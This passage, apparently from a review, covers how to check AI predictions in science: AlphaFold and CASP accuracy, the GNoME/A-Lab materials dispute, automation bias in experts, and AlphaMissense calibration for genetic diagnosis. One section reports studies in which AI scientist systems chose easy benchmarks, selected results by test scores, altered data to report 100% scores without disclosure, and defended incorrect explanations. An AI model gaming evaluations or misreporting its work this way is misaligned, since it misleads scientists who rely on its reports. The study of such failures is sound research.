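If *r* is 18 ångströms, a compact arrangement with *d* = 40 has a radius of 27 ångströms, and an extended one with *d* = 70 has a radius of 39. The method can easily distinguish the two, but it would not detect a wrong side chain in either. Agarwal and McShan cite a study of disordered proteins in which the radius calculated from AlphaFold's models differed substantially from the measured one.

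The resolution of a cryo-electron microscopy map determines which errors in a prediction it can reveal. Research teams built a structure of the nuclear pore complex by fitting AlphaFold models into maps with resolutions of 12 to 23 ångströms. Maps at this resolution can show that a subunit has the wrong overall shape or position, but they cannot test the positions of its atoms. Crystallography can, provided that the researcher checks the map for bias from the starting model.

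A prediction can be right even when it doesn't match the experimental structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that predictions almost always agree less well with structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), for reasons that nobody fully understands. In the 2024 contest, an assessor compared predictions and experimental structures with the microscope maps and, as a result, suggested improvements to three of the experimental structures.

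### Base rates in large screens

Even an accurate test produces mostly false leads when real cases are rare. Take a screen of 10,000 candidate molecules of which 1%, or 100, really bind. The model flags 80% of the real binders, which makes 80, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495. Only 80 of the 575 flagged molecules, or 14%, are real. In general, the share of flagged candidates that are real is

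$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s+(1-b)f}$$

where *b* is the share of all candidates that are real (the base rate), *s* is the share of real ones that the model flags, and *f* is the share of the others that it flags by mistake.

The same model would score far better on a typical benchmark. If half the test molecules were real binders, 94% of those it flagged would be real binders. A developer could honestly report that figure, but a chemist who expected it to hold in a screen would waste most of the laboratory's time.

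A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Applying another test with the same error rates to the 575 flagged molecules would leave 64 real ones and about 25 false ones, raising the real share to 72%. If the second test is a similar model that repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 248 false ones remain and the share rises only to 21%. This is a strong argument for following a computer screen with a cheap experiment instead of another program.

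Screens for protein interactions need extremely low false-alarm rates. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a search through 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins that identified 1,505 new interactions. If 20% of those were false, the method wrongly flagged about one pair in 28,000. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 8,300 false interactions, more than five times the number reported. Benchmarks with a few hundred non-interacting pairs are much too small to measure rates this low.

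### Which predictions to test first

A prediction is worth testing when *pC* > *T*, where *p* is the chance that the prediction is wrong, *C* is the loss from relying on it if it is wrong, and *T* is the cost of the test. The table applies this rule to three invented cases.

| Planned use | Chance of error | Cost of acting on an error | Expected loss | Cost of the test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
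| Confident binding pocket, for a drug programme | 10% | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Uncertain interface, for a year of one student's work | 40% | $60,000 | $24,000 | $5,000 |
| Very uncertain loop, for an illustration in a talk | 70% | $500 | $350 | $5,000 |

Every prediction except the least reliable one is worth testing. If its budget is limited, the laboratory should start with the interface, where each dollar of testing avoids $4.80 of expected loss, compared with $1.33 for the pocket. A cheaper experiment that could expose the most likely faults in the predicted pocket might put the pocket first.

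The rule assumes that the test is always right. If the test catches only a share *s* of errors, the benefit falls to *spC*, and if it sometimes rejects correct predictions, the researcher must also subtract the value of the good projects lost that way. The largest difficulty in practice is determining *C*. A laboratory counts its own losses, but a wrong result in a public database can also waste other people's time and money. Laboratories probably test too little when those losses are included.

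Choosing the most valuable predictions to test does not reveal how often the model is right, because these may be unusually easy or difficult. To learn the error rate, researchers need a random sample, and it must be large enough. If all *n* predictions in such a sample turn out to be correct, the highest error rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

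If scientists test 30 predictions and all are correct, they can rule out an error rate above about 10%. DeepECTransformer's developers reported three successes out of three, which rule out only rates above 63%. Even if all three predictions, including the one for YciO, had been right and randomly chosen, the error rate could still have been the 54% that de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues later found.

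### CASP and its latest round

A blind test measures how often a method is right on cases whose answers its developers could not have seen. CASP, the contest that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, runs a blind test every two years. Laboratories that are about to solve a protein's structure give the organisers its sequence. Under CASP's call for targets, the laboratories may not publish or present anything about the structure until the modelling period ends. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the category they judge, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

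The contest is useful partly because it exposes failures. Its founder, John Moult, told Chen (*How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*) that without such clear results, the field would have pursued some unsuccessful methods for years.

CASP scores the predicted backbone of a single protein with GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The score is the average of the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. Scores in the 20s and 30s mean the prediction looks nothing like the protein. In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. The best entries for single proteins had a median score above 90, almost the same as two years earlier. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise the contest, think most of these predictions are already as close to the measured structures as experimental uncertainty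 allows. Size was the main remaining difficulty. No entry reached 90 for 21 proteins or parts of proteins, and 18 of these came from targets of at least 500 residues.

Predictions in other categories were less accurate. The most successful group at predicting complexes of antibodies with their targets still scored poorly on three of eight. RNA predictions were poor unless the PDB contained a related structure. Groups predicted a previously unknown shape reasonably accurately for only one of ten targets with several distinct shapes.

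Predictions of how strongly ligands bind had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.42 with the measurements, which means they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions did not improve when the organisers then gave entrants the measured structures of the complexes, so more accurate poses alone would not have helped those methods.

For almost every ligand in CASP16, at least one group predicted an accurate pose, but most individual methods failed on a substantial number. The best result for each target therefore overstates what a user can expect from any one method, and someone with a new ligand does not know which method to believe. AlphaFold's own scores help with a related problem, choosing among many models of one protein. A group called MassiveFold supplied about 8,040 AlphaFold models for each of many targets. The model with the best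 AlphaFold score typically scored about 0.02 lower than the best one available on lDDT, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Models picked by the leading outside scoring methods scored about 0.05 lower than the best.

In 2026 the organisers aimed the contest at these weak areas, asking for immune complexes, ligands, RNA and DNA, proteins with several shapes, and large or poorly documented proteins (CASP, 2026). As a rule of thumb in the call for targets, anything AlphaFold 3 models well is probably too easy. CASP17's average scores will therefore be a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary proteins, and comparing them directly with scores from earlier rounds could make progress look like decline.

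The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. The same day, Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, announced that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their structures. The information came from the supercomputer centre and consists of rankings. These do not show how accurate the winning predictions were, because a method can come first on immune complexes and still get many of them wrong.

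CASP's funding has been uncertain. An NIH grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists an award of $638,990 for 2024 and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025. At the prices Mohnen and Gans give, that would pay for two to six experimental structures. *Science* reported in 2025 that the contest was running out of money. The 2026 round went ahead, and CASP's website still names the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the NIH, as its sponsor.

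### GNoME's crystals and the A-Lab

Researchers in materials science have tried to automate experiments as well as predictions. The best-known attempt led to a dispute that shows how a check can go wrong.

In November 2023, Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, which presented GNoME, a neural network that estimates the energy of a proposed crystal. The researchers generated candidates, many by swapping elements in known crystals, and used GNoME to pick the promising ones. They checked these with density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation, and trained the network further on the results. They reported 2.2 million structures that appeared stable compared with previously known materials. About 381,000 of them still appeared stable when the new structures were also compared with one another.

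A crystal counts as "stable" here if no combination of other known compounds with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy. The calculation applies at absolute zero and considers only competitors that someone has listed. It does not show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful. The paper reported that other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures. This is evidence for the method, but it covers only 0.2% of the final list, and chemists tend to make compounds that they already expect to work.

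A second paper published on the same day, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), described a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called the A-Lab. Its robots mix powders, heat them and take X-ray measurements. Software proposes recipes from earlier literature, interprets the measurements, and tries a new recipe if the first one fails. The paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The team had chosen the targets using data from Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials.

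Chemists challenged both papers. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each of the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose elements are arranged less regularly than predicted. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list in a perspective article in *Chemistry of Materials*. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful, and noted that many on the list contained scarce radioactive elements. They thought the method was promising but wanted it to draw on more expertise in synthesis and crystallography.

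Cheetham and Seshadri questioned the value of a list of predictions, whereas Leeman and colleagues questioned whether an experiment had confirmed any predictions. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that others had made hundreds of the predicted structures. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software did, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

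### Ordered predictions and disordered powders

The A-Lab identified its products by powder diffraction. X-rays scattered from a powder of tiny crystals produce a row of peaks, whose positions depend on the distances between layers of atoms. Chemists interpret the peaks with Rietveld refinement. They calculate the pattern a proposed structure would produce, then adjust details such as the spacing of the atoms and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern fits the data as well as possible.

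With so many adjustable quantities, a wrong structure can fit the data fairly well. An experienced chemist looks for implausible values and for peaks the model does not explain. Leeman and colleagues concluded that software could not yet do this reliably. Nobody had reported making the A-Lab's targets, so the lab also had no measured patterns for them and simulated the patterns from calculated structures. The software therefore checked the product partly against the prediction.

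Disorder makes the problem worse. GNoME and similar programs predict ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. In real crystals, elements of similar size and charge often share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have identical compositions and nearly identical diffraction patterns. Order mainly adds some extra peaks. In a simple crystal where two elements alternate, the strength of an extra peak relative to a main one is roughly

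$$\frac{I_{\text{extra}}}{I_{\text{main}}}\approx\left(\frac{Z_A-Z_B}{Z_A+Z_B}\right)^2$$

where *Z* is the number of electrons in an atom of each element. For aluminium and niobium, with 13 and 41 electrons, the ratio is about 27%, so the extra peaks are easy to see. For chromium and iron, with 24 and 26, it is 0.16%, and the peaks would disappear into the noise of a routine scan. A good fit to the ordered structure would then be no evidence against the disordered one.

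Heat often favours disorder. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the disorder lowers the free energy at temperature *T* by *kT* ln 2 per position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C, a typical temperature for making such powders, this is about 0.076 electronvolts. An ordered crystal that is only 0.03 electronvolts per position more stable at absolute zero would therefore be less stable than the disordered one in the furnace. The disordered crystal could become ordered as it cools, but its atoms may by then move too slowly. A correct calculation of stability at absolute zero can therefore describe a crystal that does not form.

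Neutron measurements could settle some of these cases, because iron and chromium nuclei scatter neutrons quite differently. In the same simple crystal, the extra peaks would be about 20% as strong as the main ones, so if they were missing, the ordered structure would be wrong. But neutron measurements require a reactor or a large accelerator, so a robotic laboratory cannot run one after every batch.

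In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that readers could misinterpret the claims of novelty in their A-Lab paper. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They changed "novel" materials to "inorganic" materials in the paper's title. They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had included it by mistake.

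The researchers reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers for *Nature* assessed the new analysis. Szymanski and colleagues report that the platform's conclusion was correct for 36 of 40 claimed successes, and that X-ray diffraction alone was inconclusive for the other four. If the removed compound is also excluded from the original 58 targets, the success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%.

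In the correction, the A-Lab team largely concedes the objection about novelty but rejects the claim that most of the identifications were wrong. Some of the disagreement about disorder remains, because reanalysing X-ray patterns by hand cannot recover peaks too weak to measure. The lab's robots seem able to make many of the intended compounds, but their success rate cannot be applied to GNoME's 381,000 structures, because the team selected its 58 targets for synthesis rather than drawing them at random from that list.

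## Whether experts notice when a prediction is wrong

Plans for using AI predictions safely usually include an expert to catch errors. Experts do catch some. A biochemist who had studied YciO years earlier recognised that its predicted function was wrong, and chemists disputed the A-Lab's identifications. But these cases don't show how often experts miss errors. To measure that, researchers have to test experts on predictions whose accuracy the researchers already know.

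The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (missing a problem the system did not flag). A chemist who designs a drug for a wrongly predicted pocket makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a protein's second fold because AlphaFold showed only the first makes an error of omission. A related worry is deskilling, the loss of an ability that people stop practising once a machine does the task.

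### Experts and automated predictions in structural biology

Hardly anyone has tested whether scientists notice when a predicted structure is wrong. The CASP prediction contest offers indirect evidence, because some groups enter fully automated programs, called servers, while others may add human judgement. In 2020, servers had 72 hours per target. Human groups had two weeks for most targets and could see the servers' predictions first, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*.

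*AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) describes two entries to the 2024 round that used the same model. For one, Elofsson submitted the five structures that the AlphaFold 3 server returned, with manual help only for a few difficult inputs. For the other, he ran the server more often and chose among the results using AlphaFold's scores and his own inspection. This did not significantly improve the predictions. Single domains had little room for improvement, since all but four of the predictions scored above 80 on GDT_TS. Complexes had much more room, with an average DockQ of 0.53, but choosing by hand did not help there either. This was a small test, with one expert and one model.

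Other CASP results look better for human judgement but are harder to interpret. *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* reports that one laboratory's human group averaged a DockQ of 0.626 on complexes, while its server averaged 0.542. The human group also had better sequence alignments and used AlphaFold 3, which may explain most of the gap. Expert judgement seems to add most where the models are still poor. Human-guided modelling still beat the servers for RNA and DNA in 2024 (*Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*), whereas servers had already taken two of the top three places for single proteins in the previous round (*Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*).

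A drug discovery study made a more direct comparison, although it used docking instead of AI. Lyu and colleagues tested molecules that a docking program had ranked highly for the dopamine D4 receptor. According to the drug discovery blog Practical Fragments (2019), they picked 124 by hand and another 114 by docking score alone. Inspecting the molecules by eye did not raise the share that worked, but the hand-picked ones tended to bind more strongly (*G protein-coupled receptors*).

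Scientists also miss errors that are easy to find. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports on studies that found fabricated citations in thousands of papers, probably from the use of AI. Looking up a citation is enough to expose a fabricated one and takes far less work than finding a misplaced side chain, but many authors and reviewers evidently do not do it.

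### Wrong suggestions in medicine

Medical researchers have tested experts more systematically. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

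| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures overstate the danger in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so part of the difference in accuracy may be because right suggestions helped rather than because wrong ones did harm.

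Sánchez also reviews an eye-tracking study of errors of omission. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

Warnings and training do not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed such advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*). Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. In another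 experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

Some evidence suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to check the advice. Where experts did tasks like those in their jobs, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. But the bias does occur in real clinics. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a heart-recording program's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

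A structural biologist usually has days to think about a prediction and can order an experiment. The extra time may help less than expected, since studies disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation (*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026)). A bigger difference is that a radiologist can check the AI against the mammogram, while a biologist looking at a predicted structure sees only the model's output. Radiologists also learn fairly soon from biopsies which judgements were wrong, whereas a biologist may wait months for a measured structure or never get one. The medical results therefore apply best to scientists who can compare the prediction with their own data, such as a crystallographer with a clear density map. Without such data, even an expert free of automation bias would miss many errors.

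### Skill after routine AI use

In colonoscopy, AI systems mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction (795) and the three months after (648). The same 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 earlier procedures, performed both sets. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

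The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else that changed over those months may still explain the effect.

Okumura and colleagues found the opposite, according to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. They studied more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years and found no decline in doctors' performance without AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved. The study came from a single centre, and its authors included developers of the system. Together, the two studies don't settle whether using AI erodes doctors' skills.

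Nobody seems to have measured whether structural biologists are losing skills as they rely on predictions. One skill at risk is building a protein chain into a density map without a prediction to follow. Crystallographers now need this skill less often, but it is most important when the prediction is wrong.

### When review makes results worse

Expert review can also make good predictions worse. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to the model helped so little, although the researchers suggest that some physicians may have dismissed correct answers that conflicted with their first impression.

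A short calculation shows when review helps. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct answers. The error rate after review is

$$e' = e(1-h) + (1-e)f$$

A reviewer who corrects half of a model's errors and overturns 3% of its correct answers would lower a 10% error rate to 7.7%, but would raise a 2% error rate to 3.9%. Reviewers therefore have to become more reluctant to overrule models as the models improve. A laboratory can avoid much of this harm by having the reviewer send doubtful predictions for testing, because a mistaken doubt then leads to an unnecessary experiment instead of replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

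People and AI do work well together on some tasks. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Sánchez proposes that the results differ from those of Goh's trial because the AI's output was easier to check. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation.

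### Failures that a finished paper hides

The same difficulty arises with AI scientist systems, programs that use language models to plan a study, run it and write the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They invented a puzzle about strings of coloured shapes so that the systems could not have seen the answers in training, and looked for four kinds of failure.

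| Suspected failure | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest of five levels 47% of the time when it could see earlier scores, and 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list. |
| Training on the test data | Neither system did this, but both sometimes used only part of the data or made up their own, and some of the papers did not mention it. |
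| Reporting only flattering measures | There was no sign of deliberate misuse, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed the measures. The AI Scientist v2 often substituted others. |
| Selecting results by their test scores | Both systems did this. When the researchers reversed the test scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training results in 49% of trials, up from none. |

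For the second test, Luo and colleagues corrupted 20% or 30% of the labels, so a sound method should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, after replacing or cutting down the data. Anyone who read only the resulting paper would take that score for a success.

The researchers then asked a separate language model to audit projects from both systems. Half of the projects contained the failure in question, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The auditor reached 51% with the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code. With the logs and code, it still flagged 30% of the projects without the failure. If only one project in ten had the failure, about 22% of the flagged projects would have it.

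These figures do not show how well human reviewers would do, and the researchers inserted some of the failures by hand. The language models are also well behind current ones. But the same auditor did much better with the extra material, so much of the evidence for detecting failures was in the logs and code.

An AI system's own explanation is a poor substitute for such records. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), three of five AI agents defended physically incorrect accounts of their results. Mo argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) that scientists can usually trust a colleague's explanation because the colleague, unlike an AI agent, has a reputation to lose. A better approach is to test the claim itself. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three hypotheses from the AI system KOSMOS against null models, simple baselines that show what to expect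 if the claimed effect did not exist.

A reviewer of a predicted structure needs information such as the input, the model version, the structures from rejected runs and the closest match in the training data. Above all, the reviewer needs a measurement that the prediction should match.

### Ways of organising review

*Trusting the Tool* cites experimental evidence that asking experts to judge before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. The answer can still influence them afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's output, and then gave a reason for any change. They changed ratings sometimes because they noticed a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust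 in the AI. A crystallographer could do the same by building an uncertain loop from the electron density map before opening the prediction.

Planting known errors among real predictions would show how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors and find 30 real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, there were probably about 50 real errors, and about 20 remain. Researchers have planted errors to measure automation bias, but no trial seems to have tested the practice as a safeguard. Planting errors could make reviewers too suspicious. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when a list contains more cancers than usual. Whoever plants the errors must also remove them before the predictions reach a database.

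No study has directly tested the effect of requiring people to state why they accepted a prediction. Sánchez supports a proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected AI advice, with a reason beyond the fact that the system gave it. Dratsch told RSNA, a radiology society, that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. The rule would work only if reviewers insisted on reasons independent of the model, such as "mutating these residues stopped the binding", and rejected ones like "the pLDDT is above 90", which only repeats the model's confidence score.

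Regular periods of work without AI are meant to preserve skill. In the only relevant study, however, the Polish centres already used AI on some dates and not others, and detection without it still fell. A different schedule might work better, but no trial seems to have compared schedules. The days without AI did let Budzyń and colleagues find the decline.

None of these methods is practical for millions of predictions. Mo proposes automated checks of every prediction, human inspection of flagged items and a random sample, and full review of high-stakes claims. This scheme is also untested, but the random sample is essential for estimating the error rate.

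## Rules for using predictions in genetic diagnosis and drug approval

An institution can decide in advance how much weight a prediction gets, instead of leaving that to each reviewer. Medical geneticists have gone furthest, assigning points to each kind of evidence and limiting how many a computer prediction can earn. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a looser system for medicines, in which a company would have to supply more evidence about an AI model when more depends on the model's output.

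### Missense variants and AlphaMissense

A missense variant is a change in a gene that replaces one amino acid in the protein with another. Some cause serious disease, while others have no noticeable effect. Laboratories that sequence patients' genes sort variants into five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign and benign. Doctors cannot use an uncertain variant to guide treatment. About 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their links to disease, are uncertain, according to *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026).

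AlphaFold is a poor guide to these variants because it often predicts the original structure even after damaging mutations. *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (2023) describes AlphaMissense, a separate program that Google DeepMind adapted from AlphaFold. The developers fine-tuned it on how often variants occur in humans and other primates. A variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a severe inherited disease, so frequency can partly replace medical diagnoses in training. AlphaMissense gives each variant a score from 0 (probably benign) to 1 (probably pathogenic).

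The developers scored all 71 million possible missense variants. According to Inside Precision Medicine, they labelled 32% likely pathogenic and 57% likely benign, while human experts had classified only 0.1%.

### How laboratories combine evidence

Most laboratories follow guidelines that two American professional bodies, the ACMG and the AMP, published in 2015. The evidence about a genetic variant can include how common it is, whether affected relatives carry it, how the altered protein behaves in an experiment, and how prediction tools score it. Each item counts as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong evidence.

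Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, showed that these rules closely match a calculation of probability. It starts from a 10% chance that the variant is pathogenic, and each item of evidence multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times O_1\times O_2\times\cdots$$

Here *p* is the probability that the variant is pathogenic, and each *O* is the strength of one piece of evidence, expressed as odds. Evidence that a variant is benign divides the odds instead.

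| Strength | Odds | Points | Probability from this item alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 1 | 19% |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 2 | 32% |
| Strong | 18.7 | 4 | 68% |
| Very strong | 350 | 8 | 97% |

Points simplify the arithmetic because adding them is equivalent to multiplying odds. Six points bring the probability to 90%, the threshold for "likely pathogenic", and ten bring it above 99%, the threshold for "pathogenic". A strong prediction alone therefore leaves a variant uncertain.

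### Calibrating the prediction tools

The 2015 guidelines let predictions count only as supporting evidence, and only if all the tools a laboratory consulted agreed. ClinGen, a consortium that develops standards for interpreting variants, has since set limits based on each tool's measured accuracy. ClinGen researchers calibrated 13 tools by measuring how often variants with a given score are pathogenic (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022, *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*).

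The researchers collected 11,834 variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic or benign, leaving out any they knew had been used to train the tools. They then calculated the share of pathogenic variants in a window of at least 100 variants around each score. ClinVar contains a much higher share of pathogenic variants than the general population, so they reweighted the results to match an estimated real share of 4.41%. They assigned a score range a given strength of evidence only if the cautious end of the estimate met the required odds throughout the range.

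Because 4.41% is lower than Tavtigian's 10%, the required odds were higher: 2.4 for supporting evidence, 5.8 for moderate, 33.5 for strong and 1,124 for very strong. Four tools (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) could provide strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic. The widely used SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD did not provide even supporting evidence at the cut-offs their developers recommended. A CADD score of 20, which laboratories had treated as a sign of disease, was moderate evidence that a variant is benign.

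Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to AlphaMissense and two other newer tools in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*.

| AlphaMissense score | Evidence it provides | Points |
|---|---|---:|
| 0.990 or higher | Strong, pathogenic | +4 |
| 0.972 to 0.989 | Between moderate and strong, pathogenic | +3 |
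| 0.906 to 0.971 | Moderate, pathogenic | +2 |
| 0.792 to 0.905 | Supporting, pathogenic | +1 |
| 0.170 to 0.791 | None | 0 |
| 0.100 to 0.169 | Supporting, benign | −1 |
| 0.071 to 0.099 | Moderate, benign | −2 |
| 0.070 or lower | Between moderate and strong, benign | −3 |

The 2015 guidelines have no three-point level, which ClinGen included in anticipation of the next edition.

AlphaMissense's developers had called variants likely pathogenic from a score of 0.564, which earns no points. They had chosen a threshold that was right 90% of the time on known disease variants, but this accuracy depends on how many of the test variants are pathogenic. If half of them are, a score above the threshold multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by nine, which raises a starting probability of 4.41% to only 29%. The 29% is an average over all scores above the threshold, and a variant that barely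 passes has a lower probability than one scoring 0.99.

Bergquist and colleagues also object to the developers' use of "likely pathogenic", which in a clinic implies a 90% probability based on several kinds of evidence. They found that AlphaMissense was at best modestly better than the older tools.

Some laboratories worried that the new rules would assign strong evidence to too many variants. Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations*, checked this in 300 patients with suspected rare diseases. The typical patient had about 75 rare missense variants in genes linked to disease. With each of the four older tools, a median of one variant per patient reached the strong level, few enough for a specialist to examine individually.

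### Double counting and the rule of one tool

The multiplication in Tavtigian's formula is valid only if the items of evidence are independent, apart from their common link to whether the variant is pathogenic. Suppose two tools each give a variant a moderate result. If both rely on the same information, the second adds nothing, and the probability that the variant is pathogenic remains 32%. A laboratory that wrongly treats the results as independent would calculate 68%.

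This mistake can change a diagnosis. Suppose the variant also has moderate evidence from a laboratory experiment. The correct total is four points, which means a 68% probability that the variant is harmful, so it should be classified as uncertain. Counting the second tool raises the total to six points, and the laboratory would report the variant as likely pathogenic. About a third of variants reported this way would be harmless, although the label implies no more than a tenth.

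Real tools partly overlap. REVEL and BayesDel, for example, use other tools' scores as inputs. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* reports that AlphaMissense agreed with existing computational evidence for about 75% of the uncertain variants that had such evidence. As with structure predictors, agreement alone does not show how much the tools overlap, but it does not justify counting them as separate evidence.

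ClinGen tells laboratories to choose one tool before seeing any scores and to use it consistently. Choosing afterwards weakens the evidence even if the laboratory counts only one result. Suppose a tool finds moderate evidence of pathogenicity for 29% of pathogenic variants and 5% of benign ones, so that this result multiplies the odds of pathogenicity by 5.8. A laboratory that tries four independent tools like this and reports only the strongest evidence would find at least one moderate result for 75% of pathogenic variants and 19% of benign ones. Its reported result would then multiply the odds by only 4.0, which meets ClinGen's standard for supporting evidence but not for moderate evidence.

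A prediction can also overlap with other evidence. The guidelines award points if a variant lies in a functionally important part of the protein, but prediction tools usually take this into account already. Pejaver and colleagues recommend capping the combined score for the two at four points. Otherwise, a strong prediction and moderate evidence from location would total six points, enough to classify the variant as "likely pathogenic" without any evidence from a patient or an experiment.

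They also advise against using a tool that directly includes a variant's frequency when frequency is counted separately. AlphaMissense is less clear-cut because it was trained on population frequencies. Bergquist and colleagues calibrated it but excluded tools that rely heavily on frequency. Some overlap may remain.

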